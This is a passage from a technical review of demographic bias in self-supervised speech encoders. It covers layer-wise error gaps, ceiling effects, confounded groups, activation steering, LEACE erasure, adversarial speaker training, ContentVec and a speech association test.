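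With more groups, the formula takes all of them into account. Three equally sized groups with error rates of 20%, 20% and 35% have a gap of 6.7 points, while the best and worst differ by 15. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) class this as a mean-deviation measure, rather than one that compares only the best and worst groups. Some layers of these encoders perform poorly for every group, and Lin, Tsai and colleagues warn that a narrow gap doesn't amount to fairness in such cases.

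### Which groups fare worse

Gaps appeared from the first Transformer layer onwards in both tasks, but the groups with the most errors were not the same. On Sonos:

| Attribute | Identifying the speaker | Transcribing the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker of English | Nearly equal | Non-native speakers worse |
| Age | Children aged 9 to 16 worst, adults over 41 best | Children aged 9 to 16 worst, adults over 41 best |
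| Sex | Women worse at most layers | Hardly any difference |

A layer can therefore perform similarly for native and non-native speakers in one task but not in the other. Testing only one task would have missed either the problem that non-native speakers have with transcription or the one that women have with speaker identification.

The result for women may be partly because Sonos contains more women than men. If a layer makes voices of the same sex hard to tell apart, a woman can be mistaken for more speakers than a man can.

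The decoders identified speakers best from the earliest layers, where the gaps between groups were smallest. As identification got worse in later layers, the gaps for women and children grew. In transcription, the gaps instead widened as WER fell. They were smallest in the earliest layers, where WER was highest. In Whisper and BEST-RQ, they kept widening up to the most accurate layer, while in the other encoders they levelled off or shrank slightly just before it. In every encoder, the layers that were best for transcription had gaps close to the largest.

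The later layers, where speakers are harder to identify, also have the widest gaps in transcription error between speaker groups, which suggests that losing speaker information does not make a layer fair. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues found a significant negative correlation between word error rate and the gap in all seven self-supervised encoders for age and for native-speaker status on Sonos, and in six of the seven for dialect.

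(The correlations are probably less certain than their significance suggests. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so 24 neighbouring layers provide much less evidence than 24 independent measurements would.)

### How much of the pattern a ceiling could explain

If a layer is useless for transcription, every group's WER is near 100%, so WER can't reveal a gap between groups, however differently the layer represents them. A decoder that has learned almost nothing can output only blanks, which gives every group a WER of exactly 100%. WER can exceed 100% when a system inserts extra words, but linear decoders like these normally choose one character or a blank for each frame, and *When Less Is More?* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Sardinian, notes that systems of this type rarely insert anything.

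Frozen encoders can come very close to this limit. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) trained a linear decoder on individual layers of w2v-BERT 2.0, the encoder in the wake-word teacher, to transcribe Garhwali, a language of northern India. The WER was 85.8% at layer 16, the best layer tested, and 99.5% at layer 24. English commands are easier to transcribe, but the earliest layers of most encoders are no better suited to transcription than these layers.

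Public-health researchers know the problem well. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, worked out how far apart two equally large groups can be at a given average. If 90% of a population is vaccinated, the two halves can differ by at most 20 percentage points, with 100% of one and 80% of the other. The limit is widest when the average is 50% and falls to zero at both ends. For the gap as Herron, Hjuler and colleagues define it, which is half the difference, the limit is

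$$\text{gap} \le \min(E,\ 100\% - E)$$

or 5 points at a WER of 95% and 40 points at 60%.

Dividing the gap by the average error wouldn't solve the problem. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues decided against it because they wanted to compare the gap with overall error, and a ratio calculated from overall error would automatically depend on it. Their objection is fair, but the limit makes the undivided gap depend on overall error too.

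Relative gaps would make the transcription result look stronger. If the gap rises from 2 points at a WER of 90% to 5 points at 40%, it grows from about 2% of the average to 12.5%. But ratios are also compressed when rates are near 100%, and they depend on whether one counts failures or successes. In an example from Brazil given by Houweling and colleagues, poor women were over 20 times more likely than rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, while rich women were only 1.38 times more likely to have one.

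A calculation shows how much the limits alone can do. Suppose a layer always puts one group at the same disadvantage, in the sense that the odds of an error (errors divided by correct answers) are 1.5 times as high for that group. Only the difficulty of the task changes:

| Error, better-served group | Error, worse-served group | Gap as defined above | Ratio of errors | Ratio of correct answers |
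|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 0.8 points | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 2.9 points | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 5.0 points | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 3.6 points | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| 2% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.49 | 1.01 |

From top to bottom, the table resembles the transcription results, in which the groups start close together, move apart as the layers improve, and may draw slightly closer again once errors are low. From bottom to top, it resembles speaker identification, which starts with low error in the early layers and gets worse. The two opposite patterns could therefore be two halves of one curve, with no change in how evenly the layers treat the groups. The last two columns also show opposite trends, so whether the most accurate layers are relatively the least fair depends on whether one counts words wrong or words right.

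The ceiling can't have created the gaps between groups. At any one layer it is practically the same for every attribute, yet men and women were transcribed nearly equally well while non-native speakers did worse. Because a ceiling can only hide differences, the slight disadvantage that children and non-native speakers already had in the earliest layers is, if anything, larger than measured.

It is uncertain whether the more accurate layers are less fair. Layers with a WER well under 50% would provide a cleaner test, because below 50% the largest possible gap between groups shrinks as WER falls. If the gap still widened among those layers, the cause would have to be the representation. Whisper and BEST-RQ are the most likely to show this, since their gap grew right up to the most accurate layer.

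The same doubt applies to the fine-tuning results. When Herron, Hjuler and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders for transcription, WER fell, particularly in the later layers, but the gaps hardly changed, even with adversarial training. They conclude that pre-training had already entrenched the bias. But if average WER drops from 40% to 20% while a 5-point gap stays the same, the gap doubles as a share of the average. By that measure, fine-tuning increased the disparity, although WER may have fallen for every group.

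### Fair-Speech and overlapping groups

A gap between groups also depends on who happens to be in them. In the Fair-Speech results of Veliche and colleagues, native speakers of English have a higher WER than non-native speakers, the reverse of what Sonos shows. Their figures for Whisper large-v2 include:

| Group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 482 | 6.11% |
| Non-native speakers | 111 | 3.78% |
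| Men | 272 | 7.91% |
| Women | 321 | 3.86% |
| Aged 31 to 45 | 285 | 7.48% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 129 | 3.65% |
| Black or African American | 180 | 9.52% |
| White | 124 | 3.96% |

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) treats several of these differences as warning signs. For instance, voices change little in middle age, so age does not obviously explain why a recogniser would make twice as many errors for people aged 31 to 45 as for those aged 46 to 65. It is more likely that the age groups differ in some other way.

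The researchers tested this with three recognisers, Whisper-medium and two built on wav2vec 2.0, by comparing only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except one. The differences by age and sex then disappeared on average, but Black speakers still had higher error rates and white speakers lower ones. When the researchers split the native speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers had consistently higher error rates, which explains how native speakers as a whole could have higher error rates too.

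The layer-by-layer study compares whole groups without this matching. Its gap formula also discards the sign of each difference, so a gap in favour of non-native speakers counts the same as one against them. On Fair-Speech, the correlation between lower WER and a wider gap was significant for native-speaker status in only four of the seven encoders, and ethnicity may explain some of that. The correlation for ethnicity was significant in all seven and is more reliable. Sonos is better balanced, but it has ethnicity labels for only 98 speakers, so nobody can check whether ethnicity also affects the native-speaker results there.

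The averaging method also affects group error rates. Herron, Richard and colleagues recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging over speakers, because otherwise a few people who speak a lot can dominate a group's result. The layer-by-layer study averages over recordings instead. In one of the recognisers that Veliche and colleagues trained, native and non-native speakers had almost identical overall WERs, at 4.66% and 4.71%, but in a regression that accounted for differences between individual speakers, the non-native speakers' error rate was 18% lower than the native speakers'.

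Error rates for small groups are also noisier. Herron, Richard and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference in WER takes about 35 speakers per group, if individual speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points. More recordings of the same people help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the variation between speakers. Fair-Speech has only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers.

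### Shifted sounds and scattered sounds

Error rates show that a layer works less well for some groups, but not what is wrong with its vectors. Herron, Rossato and colleagues distinguish systematic error, in which a group's sounds are shifted, from random error, in which they are only more scattered.

Wider scatter and shifted averages can produce similar error rates. In the earlier example, "bit" was at 0, "bet" at 2 and the boundary at 1. Doubling the scatter for the second accent put about 16% of its words on the wrong side. If the second accent instead has the same scatter as the first but averages 0.8 for "bit" and 2.8 for "bet", about a third of its "bit"s and almost none of its "bet"s are wrong, for an overall error rate of 17%.

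Training the recogniser on the second accent alone shows whether the sounds have shifted or are only scattered. If they have shifted, the boundary moves to 1.8 and the errors fall to about 2%. If they are only scattered, the best boundary stays at 1 and 16% of the words are still wrong.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues ran this test on six encoders: two WavLM models, two wav2vec 2.0 models, DeCoAR 2.0 and Whisper-medium. They extracted the 25 most common speech sounds from recordings of 951 people in the Sonos dataset, taking 30 examples of each sound per person. They trained linear classifiers either on speakers from a single group or on the same total number of speakers drawn equally from all groups, and tested them on people not in the training data. To keep the attributes separate, they excluded, for example, children and non-native speakers when comparing the sexes.

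Training on a single group rarely changed which groups did best. Native speakers, adults and white speakers stayed ahead of non-native speakers, children and African American speakers whichever group supplied the training data, except in the first few layers, where the order sometimes flipped but accuracy was poor for everyone. Within groups, the results varied:

- Men and women each gained from a classifier trained on their own sex, mostly in the early layers, and lost from one trained on the other.
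- Adults gained from training on adults. Training on children helped nobody, including children.
- Native speakers, and speakers in Sonos's Latino and Asian dialect groups, did slightly better with training on their own group at many layers, but not significantly so in every encoder.
- White speakers gained very little, and African American speakers nothing.

The gains for men and women, and the smaller gains by dialect, are evidence of systematic error. But the gains are small, particularly in the later layers, which suggests that systematic error explains only a minor part of the gaps. Some sounds gained much more than others, and these were largely the same sounds in all six encoders, so an average over 25 sounds hides some real shifts.

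The lack of a gain for children is weak evidence against a shift in their sounds, because the sounds could be both shifted and scattered. Training on scattered examples makes a classifier less accurate, which can cancel any gain from having the right centres.

These encoders had all been fine-tuned for speech recognition, unlike the one in the wake-word teacher. Herron, Rossato and colleagues repeated the experiments on the pre-trained versions and found the same patterns, with somewhat more evidence of systematic error.

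### Distances within one person's speech

They also measured scatter directly. For each speaker and each layer, they rescaled the vectors to a standard spread and used PCA to keep the directions that account for 95% of the variation. Then they took each example of a sound and measured its squared distance to the three nearest examples of the same sound by the same speaker. Averaged over the 30 examples, this is

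$$D = \frac{1}{30 \cdot 3}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\ \sum_{j \in N_3(i)} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of example $i$ and $N_3(i)$ is the set of its three nearest neighbours.

Distance to the nearest neighbours is a less simple measure than distance to a sound's average, but the average can mislead when a sound's examples form separate clusters. In the later layers of WavLM Large, one speaker's examples of "r" form two. If each cluster is tight, a classifier may recognise the examples in both easily. Every example is still close to its nearest neighbours but far from the average, which lies between the clusters.

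Children had higher values of $D$ than adults for every sound, and African American speakers had higher values than white speakers. Latino and Asian speakers had higher values than native speakers for most sounds by the final layers, but the results were less consistent in the middle layers. Men and women had about the same values. The groups with higher values also had more errors in classifying sounds, where the difference between the best and worst groups was 2.7% to 4.2% for age and 1.9% to 3.5% for ethnicity. Herron, Rossato and colleagues attribute these errors more to scatter than to shifted centres because of this match and the small gains from single-group training.

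They also report that sounds with less scatter are easier to classify, in every encoder and for every attribute. This supports the measure but adds less to the argument about groups, because much of the correlation could come from differences between sounds. If "s" is tightly clustered and easy to classify for all speakers, while some vowel is scattered and hard to classify for all of them, the correlation would appear even if all groups were equal.

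Rescaling each speaker's vectors also makes $D$ depend on the distance between vowels, not just on scatter. Suppose two people are equally consistent in each vowel, but one keeps the vowels half as far apart, as someone whose first language has fewer vowels might. Rescaling both people's vectors to the same overall spread makes the second person look more scattered. That person's vowels really are harder to tell apart, but the cause would be a consistent feature of the accent, which is closer to a systematic difference than to scatter.

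Some of the scatter may also come from the labels. The researchers located each sound with an automatic aligner that uses an American English dictionary. If a speaker says a word differently from the dictionary, or the aligner misplaces a boundary, the wrong stretch of audio goes into the average for that sound. The researchers acknowledge that such mistakes may be more common for some groups. Some of the variation is presumably in the speech itself, since a person still learning a sound will pronounce it less consistently.

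### Scatter without a trace of the speaker

$D$ compares each speaker only with themselves, so differences between voices can't cause a high value. For the same reason, removing speaker identity doesn't necessarily reduce $D$. Subtracting a speaker's average voice shifts all of that person's vectors by the same amount, which doesn't change the distances between them.

Removing all speaker and group information from a layer could still leave one group with more recognition errors than another. Suppose a layer puts every sound in one of four positions in a row. For speakers in one group, "bit" lands in position 1 or 2 equally often, and "bet" in position 3 or 4 equally often. For speakers in the other group, both words land in all four positions equally often. If everyone says the two words equally often, every speaker fills the four positions equally, so no classifier can identify the speaker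 or their group from a vector. But a recognizer that labels positions 1 and 2 "bit" and positions 3 and 4 "bet" gets every word right for the first group and half of them wrong for the second.

In the earlier example of two accents with swapped vectors, a recogniser given the accent could have corrected the errors. It couldn't do so here because the layer no longer contains the information that distinguishes the second group's words.

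Real encoders don't make speakers fully anonymous. Herron, Rossato and colleagues could predict sex, age, dialect and ethnicity fairly well from single speech sounds at every layer, even after normalising each recording to remove its constant features. They suspect that general information about the voice survived the normalisation, so they didn't treat this result as a measure of shifted sounds. So in the later layers of the fine-tuned encoders, a speaker's group can still be predicted from a vector, but training a classifier on that group alone does little to correct the group's errors.

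## Experiments that remove or shift speaker information

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a speaker's group, but a recogniser built on that layer may not use it. To find out whether the information causes unequal errors between groups, researchers have to change that information and count the errors again. Some edit the vectors inside a trained network, and others change how the network is trained.

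### Steering one group towards another

Suppose a recogniser makes more errors for Spanish speakers than for native English speakers, and the two groups have different average vectors at some layer. With activation steering, one could add the difference between the averages to every vector from a Spanish speaker at that layer and let the later layers run as usual. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis tried this in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, without retraining, on Whisper-medium and on Large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 that already transcribe speech.

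They first probed every layer with recordings from Common Voice. The table gives the best macro-F1 score for each attribute, with the layer in brackets.

| Attribute | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.941 (9) | 0.939 (12) | 0.924 (10) | 0.500 |
| Accent (5 regions) | 0.696 (17) | 0.649 (13) | 0.544 (11) | 0.190 |
| Age (5 bands) | 0.397 (13) | 0.375 (8) | 0.354 (6) | 0.199 |

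For steering, they paired a group that had a higher WER (the source, $S$) with one that had a lower WER (the target, $T$). One way to get a direction is to subtract the source group's average vector from the target group's:

$$v = \bar{h}_T - \bar{h}_S$$

The other way is to use the weights of a probe that separates the two groups. Bourrel and colleagues trained their probes on standardised vectors, so they divided each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding number to get back to the encoder's own units. In both cases they then added the direction to every frame $h_t$ at one layer:

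$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far the frames move. They steered only the source group's recordings, so any fall in that group's WER narrows the gap by the same amount.

They tried many combinations of recogniser, layer, direction and strength, then reran 22, mostly promising ones. The source group's WER fell in 18, but the 95% interval for the change was entirely below zero in only nine. The largest fall was 0.684 percentage points, while the WER gaps between paired groups were as large as 16.4 points, for speakers from South Asia and England with wav2vec 2.0.

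Bourrel and colleagues followed four of the reruns through the network. "Classed as target" is the share of the source group's recordings that a probe just after the steered layer assigned to the target group. The last column is the change in WER divided by the original gap.

| Recogniser | Steering | Classed as target | WER before | Change in WER (points) | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
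| HuBERT | Spanish to English speakers | 2.78% → 47.22% | 11.957% | −0.684 | 8% narrower |
| HuBERT | Teenagers to people in their forties | 17.87% → 98.48% | 27.618% | −0.440 | 4% narrower |
| Whisper | Men to women | 5.52% → 99.87% | 12.806% | −0.237 | 31% narrower |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Men to women | 8.09% → 99.87% | 36.760% | +0.118 | 3% wider |

WER improved most in the run that moved the fewest recordings across the probe's boundary, but this result is based on only 36 recordings. Whisper's gap shrank by almost a third, but it started at only 0.76 points.

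### How a probe can flip without changing the transcript

In the wav2vec 2.0 run, Bourrel and colleagues steered the representations of men's recordings at layer 4, using a probe's weights as the direction. The probe at the next layer then classified nearly all of these recordings as women's. Word error rate rose from 36.760% to 36.879%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

A linear probe's prediction is easy to flip by shifting the hidden state $h$ along the probe's own weights $v$. The probe's score is $v^\top h$ plus a constant, so adding $\alpha v/\lVert v \rVert$ to $h$ raises the score by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$ for every recording. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore puts every recording on the same side of the boundary. The next layer has its own probe, but much of the shift carries over because each Transformer layer adds its result to its input.

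By the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, the effect of steering had almost disappeared. The probe at that layer classified 39.67% of the men's recordings as women's without steering and 40.56% with it. That could explain why WER didn't fall. In Whisper, however, the effect lasted. Steering raised the share of men's recordings classified as women's at the last encoder layer from 5.13% to 96.53%, but WER still fell by only 0.237 points. Whisper's decoder evidently makes little use of the direction that separates men from women.

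A single vector also can't correct most of the problems described in the previous sections, because it moves all of a speaker's sounds by the same amount at the steered layer. This might correct a shift that every sound shares, but it can't undo an accent that moves one vowel up and another down, and it doesn't reduce scatter. In the example of two accents that swap "bit" and "bet", the group averages are identical, so there would be no direction to add.

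High probe accuracy at a layer also does not reliably indicate that steering will work well there. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best result from steering with group averages was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, however, the correlation was 0.64.

The nine favourable intervals probably overstate the benefit. Bourrel and colleagues chose the reruns after seeing earlier results, and the intervals don't correct for that selection. They also didn't systematically compare their directions with random ones, so some of the gains might have come from any small disturbance. On the other hand, they padded recordings to 30 seconds and included the padding when averaging. For a five-second recording, five-sixths of the average would be padding, so the directions may fit actual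 speech badly, and a better estimate of them could improve the results.

Even then, the method requires each speaker's group before transcription. Bourrel and colleagues took the groups from labels in the data. Product developers would have to ask users for their group or guess it, and the researchers argue that gains this small don't justify doing either.

### Larger gains on selected recordings

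*Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from nearly the same method. The researchers steered accented speech towards standard English in the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. WER fell from 37.3% to 3.5% for Canadian speakers, from 26.7% to 6.8% for Scottish speakers and from 14.3% to 10.2% for Hindi speakers. They estimated each steering direction from speakers and sentences that were not in the test. Steering worked best in layers 15 to 19 of 32.

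However, Sun and colleagues selected the test recordings using the unmodified model's transcripts, by default taking 100 recordings it had transcribed perfectly and 100 in which it had made mistakes. This makes steering look safer than it might be in ordinary use. Suppose steering repairs 40% of the faulty transcripts and spoils 5% of the correct ones. In the test, the number of faulty transcripts would fall from 100 to 65. Among 1,000 ordinary recordings with 50 faulty transcripts, it would rise to about 78.

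They also tried four strengths at each of the 32 layers on these recordings, and used the same recordings for the final comparison. With 128 settings to choose from, some will do well by luck. The results still suggest that accent steering deserves a test on unselected speech. That test should preferably include the error rate for standard-English speakers, because nobody can calculate how much the gap changed without it.

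### Erasing sex from every layer

Another approach is to try to make the groups indistinguishable, rather than move one towards another. LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, gives all groups the same average vector while changing the vectors as little as possible. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, used it to erase the speaker's sex from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models fine-tuned for speech recognition. They erased it at the first layer, passed the altered vectors to the second, erased it again, and continued this way to the top layer.

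The repetition was necessary because, in the early layers, a linear probe could no longer predict sex from the vectors going into a layer but could predict it from the vectors coming out. Some of the information had survived in a non-linear form, and the layer made it linear again. Only the last two layers could not restore it.

The effect on WER differed between the two models:

| Model | Test recordings | WER before | WER after |
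|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases, which is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on the audiobooks. HuBERT seems to depend more than wav2vec 2.0 on linear information about sex, or on something correlated with it.

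These error rates combine men and women, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rates for the two groups became more equal. The combined rate for wav2vec 2.0 could stay at 2.8% while the rate for one sex fell and the rate for the other rose.

Krishnan and colleagues probed ten evenly spaced frames in each recording. In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, they could predict sex from the first and last frames, which are often silent, but hardly at all from the frames between them. This helps explain why erasure in the top layers does so little harm, since the frames that matter for transcription contain little linear information about the speaker's sex. A probe applied to the average of a whole recording would still detect sex in these layers.

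### Training an encoder against a speaker classifier

When researchers edit the vectors in a trained network, its later layers are still adapted to the unedited ones. Adversarial training avoids this by changing the encoder while it learns its task. Researchers attach a speaker classifier to one layer and reverse the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The two-stage group probe described earlier used the same reversal, but only to change the probe.

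Let $\theta$ stand for the encoder's parameters, $\phi$ for the classifier's and $\eta$ for the size of each update. With a transcription loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}}$ and a speaker loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}$, the updates are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

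The classifier learns to identify the speaker, while the encoder learns to make the speaker harder to identify. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to hiding the speaker relative to transcribing accurately.

$\lambda$ is hard to choose because an untrained classifier sends the encoder little but noise. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing and Adversarial*, set it to the probability that the classifier gives to the correct speaker. The classifier therefore affects the encoder strongly when that probability is 90%, and hardly at all when it is 1 in 500.

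Zhou and colleagues also studied the opposite method, speaker-enhancing training, in which the gradient keeps its normal sign, so the encoder learns to make the speaker easier to identify. The two methods can work together at different depths. Speaker information may help the lower layers interpret the sounds, and the upper layers can then discard it. The researchers took this idea from a pattern others had reported in self-supervised encoders.

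Zhou and colleagues trained their own recogniser, a 12-layer Conformer, on 300 hours of telephone calls. Enhancing speaker information at layer 5 lowered its word error rate (WER) from 12.4% to 12.0%, and adversarial training at layer 9 lowered it to 12.1%. Applying both at once did no better than either alone, but enhancing first and then training adversarially lowered WER to 11.6%. Most of that gain came from the harder of two sets of calls, where WER fell from 17.3% to 15.7%. On the easier set it fell from 7.6% to 7.5%. The gains were much smaller on clean audiobooks. They give no results by demographic group.

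The benefit of enhancement suggests that a recogniser can use information about the voice to reduce errors. Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, found a similar benefit. They sorted recordings into clusters using the output of a speaker-recognition model and gave their recogniser the cluster number as an extra input. Recognition improved for all demographic groups, especially for different accents. Their method adds information about the voice, whereas the wake-word hypothesis is that its absence could help.

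### What adversarial training does to speaker groups

Three studies by overlapping teams applied Zhou and colleagues' method to self-supervised encoders. They fine-tuned the encoders for transcription on Common Voice, with an enhancing classifier at layer 10 and an adversarial one at layer 21 of the 24-layer models. Both classifiers predicted the speaker's identity, not the speaker's group.

| What the study measured | Result with adversarial training, compared with ordinary fine-tuning | Study |
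|---|---|---|
| Sex and age in the later layers | Harder to predict | *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* |
| Dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status in the later layers | Little change | *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* |
| Gaps in WER between groups | Little change | Herron, Hjuler and colleagues |
| Gain from training a speech-sound classifier on one group | No significant change after the earliest layers | Herron, Rossato and colleagues |
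| Scatter of each speaker's sounds | Little change | Herron, Rossato and colleagues |

The enhancing classifier alone had the opposite effect, making sex and age easier to predict than after ordinary fine-tuning. It too made little difference to dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status. The results on WER gaps and speech sounds come from encoders trained with both classifiers, so they can't show the effect of either one alone.

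Dialect may have survived partly because the labels were speaker names. With 1,500 speakers, the number in the fine-tuning data of Herron, Rossato and colleagues, a classifier with no information about the voice has a loss of ln 1,500, or about 7.3. If the layer reveals only which of two equally large groups the speaker belongs to, the loss is ln 750, or about 6.6. Hiding everything about the speaker raises the loss from near zero to 7.3, and hiding the group accounts for only the last 0.7. With the $\lambda$ that Zhou and colleagues propose, the training pressure to hide the group would by then be close to zero, because the classifier assigns the correct speaker a probability of only one in 750.

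Sex and age may be easier to remove than accent because pitch and resonance distinguish individuals as well as groups, so the encoder removes information about both when it discards these cues. Discarding them also raises the transcription loss less than discarding accent information does. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* recommends trying classifiers with accent or other group labels.

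Adversarial training can also move information to where the adversary doesn't detect it. In the same study, a linear adversary removed group information less effectively than a larger network, which the researchers used instead. They then compared the main directions for speakers and groups in a WavLM trained with both classifiers. The directions were closely aligned at layer 10, but at layer 21 those for sex and native-speaker status in the Sonos recordings no longer matched the main speaker direction. The researchers take this to mean that adversarial training moved the group information rather than removing it. But layers 10 and 21 differ in many other ways, so the same two layers of a model trained without the adversary would be a better comparison.

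Adversarial training had little effect on scatter, as expected, because removing the constant part of a voice doesn't change how much its sounds scatter. If anything, the training reduced scatter very slightly for native speakers, adults and white speakers, who already had the least. Herron, Rossato and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is designed to correct shifted sounds, but scatter is the larger problem.

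Herron, Hjuler and colleagues instead recommend work on fairer pre-training. FairASR, published in 2025, intervenes at that stage. According to Lin and colleagues, it reverses the gradient of a contrastive loss over demographic labels so that recordings no longer cluster by group. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that FairASR can narrow recognition gaps while keeping overall WER comparable to ordinary models. It also faults FairASR's evaluation for giving only aggregate reductions, without detailed figures for each group, and for mainly covering data like that used in training.

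The adapter built by Shamsaie and Modarressi narrowed an accent gap without removing speaker information, so FairASR's apparent success doesn't show that hiding a speaker's demographic group is necessary. Both methods use demographic information about the training recordings, which López and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Encoders pre-trained to ignore the voice

The closest thing to a direct test of the wake-word hypothesis would use an encoder whose developers removed speaker information during pre-training without using group labels. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one, built by changing HuBERT in three places.

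Qian and colleagues used a voice-conversion system to make all 960 hours of recordings sound like one speaker, then clustered the converted audio into 100 labels. The encoder is trained to predict these labels from the recordings in their original voices.

They also made two altered copies of each recording, with the pitch and resonances scaled up or down by random factors of up to 1.4. A contrastive loss, applied several layers below the top, trained the encoder to produce similar vectors for the same moment in both copies. Finally, they gave a description of the speaker's voice to the small network that predicts the labels from the encoder's output. If predicting a label still requires information about the voice, the network can get it from this description, so the encoder's output doesn't have to contain it.

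ContentVec's speaker identification accuracy was as much as 36% lower than that of a HuBERT trained the same way but without voice conversion. Its accuracy in classifying seven accent groups was also lower, which is slightly surprising because the altered copies imitate differences in vocal tract size and pitch, not pronunciation. Qian and colleagues scale all resonances by the same factor because the ratios between them carry the content of speech. An accent that changes a vowel changes those ratios, so this part of the training preserves it as content. The accent recordings come from L2-ARCTIC, which has few speakers. If the same speakers appeared in the classifier's training and test data, it may have relied partly on recognising them, which ContentVec makes harder.

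*Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023) presents Spin, a method that needs less compute and fine-tunes only two or three layers of HuBERT or WavLM. Spin lowered speaker identification accuracy in the last layer to about 10%, slightly below ContentVec's. The speaker classifiers were trained for only 50,000 updates, so longer training might recover more speaker information.

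Spin and ContentVec improve average performance on tasks that depend on words. With a frozen encoder, ContentVec had a word error rate of 5.7%, compared with 6.5% for the comparable HuBERT. But no published test appears to have measured whether either encoder narrows differences in error rates between speaker groups. Such a test would need little new work, because the comparable HuBERT already exists and Sonos has the speaker-group labels.

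The nearest available evidence is a test of whether a speech sound is closer to another example of the same sound than to a different one. Qian and colleagues ran it with all the examples from one speaker, and again with the test sound from somebody else:

| Encoder | Error, same speaker | Error, different speaker | Cost of changing speaker (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContentVec | 5.13% | 6.32% | 1.19 |
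| HuBERT, comparable training | 6.01% | 7.20% | 1.19 |
| HuBERT, original | 6.06% | 7.37% | 1.31 |

ContentVec makes fewer errors than the comparable HuBERT both within and between speakers, but changing speaker has the same effect on its error rate. Training the encoder to ignore the voice made speech sounds easier to tell apart within one person's speech, but it improved matching between people no more than that gain would predict. These figures are averages over all speakers, so the effect of changing speaker could still have shrunk for some groups and grown for others.

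## Emotion recognition and clinical screening

Emotion recognition and clinical screening depend on how a person speaks, so they can't ignore as much of the voice as transcription, which only has to identify the words. A high pitch may be a sign of excitement, and slow, hesitant speech may be a sign of dementia. But pitch also differs between men and women, and speaking rate changes with age, so these tasks require some of the same information that reveals a speaker's demographic group.

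An emotion recogniser may miss anger more often in women than in men because the encoder represents women's anger less distinctly. A better encoder would fix that problem, but not errors that come from the labels or the classifier's training data. Annotators may have heard the same tone as angry from a man and upset from a woman, or most of the angry speakers in the training recordings may have been men.

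### An association test for voices

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, looked for bias in the encoders themselves. Their Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) adapts a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It compares two sets of voices, such as younger speakers $X$ and older speakers $Y$, with two sets of emotional recordings, pleasant ones $A$ and unpleasant ones $B$. Each recording becomes one vector. For a voice $w$, the test calculates

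$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive if the voice is more similar to the pleasant recordings than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size compares the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose two younger voices have values of 0.3 and 0.1, and two older ones have values of 0.1 and −0.1. The group means are 0.2 and 0, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.14, so $d$ is about 1.4. If every value were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would be the same. A large $d$ therefore means that the groups differ consistently, but the difference may be a tiny part of the representation.

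When every vector is rescaled to length 1, the test works like the linear classifiers discussed earlier. Its direction is the average vector for pleasant recordings minus the average vector for unpleasant ones, so it misses any group difference orthogonal to that direction.

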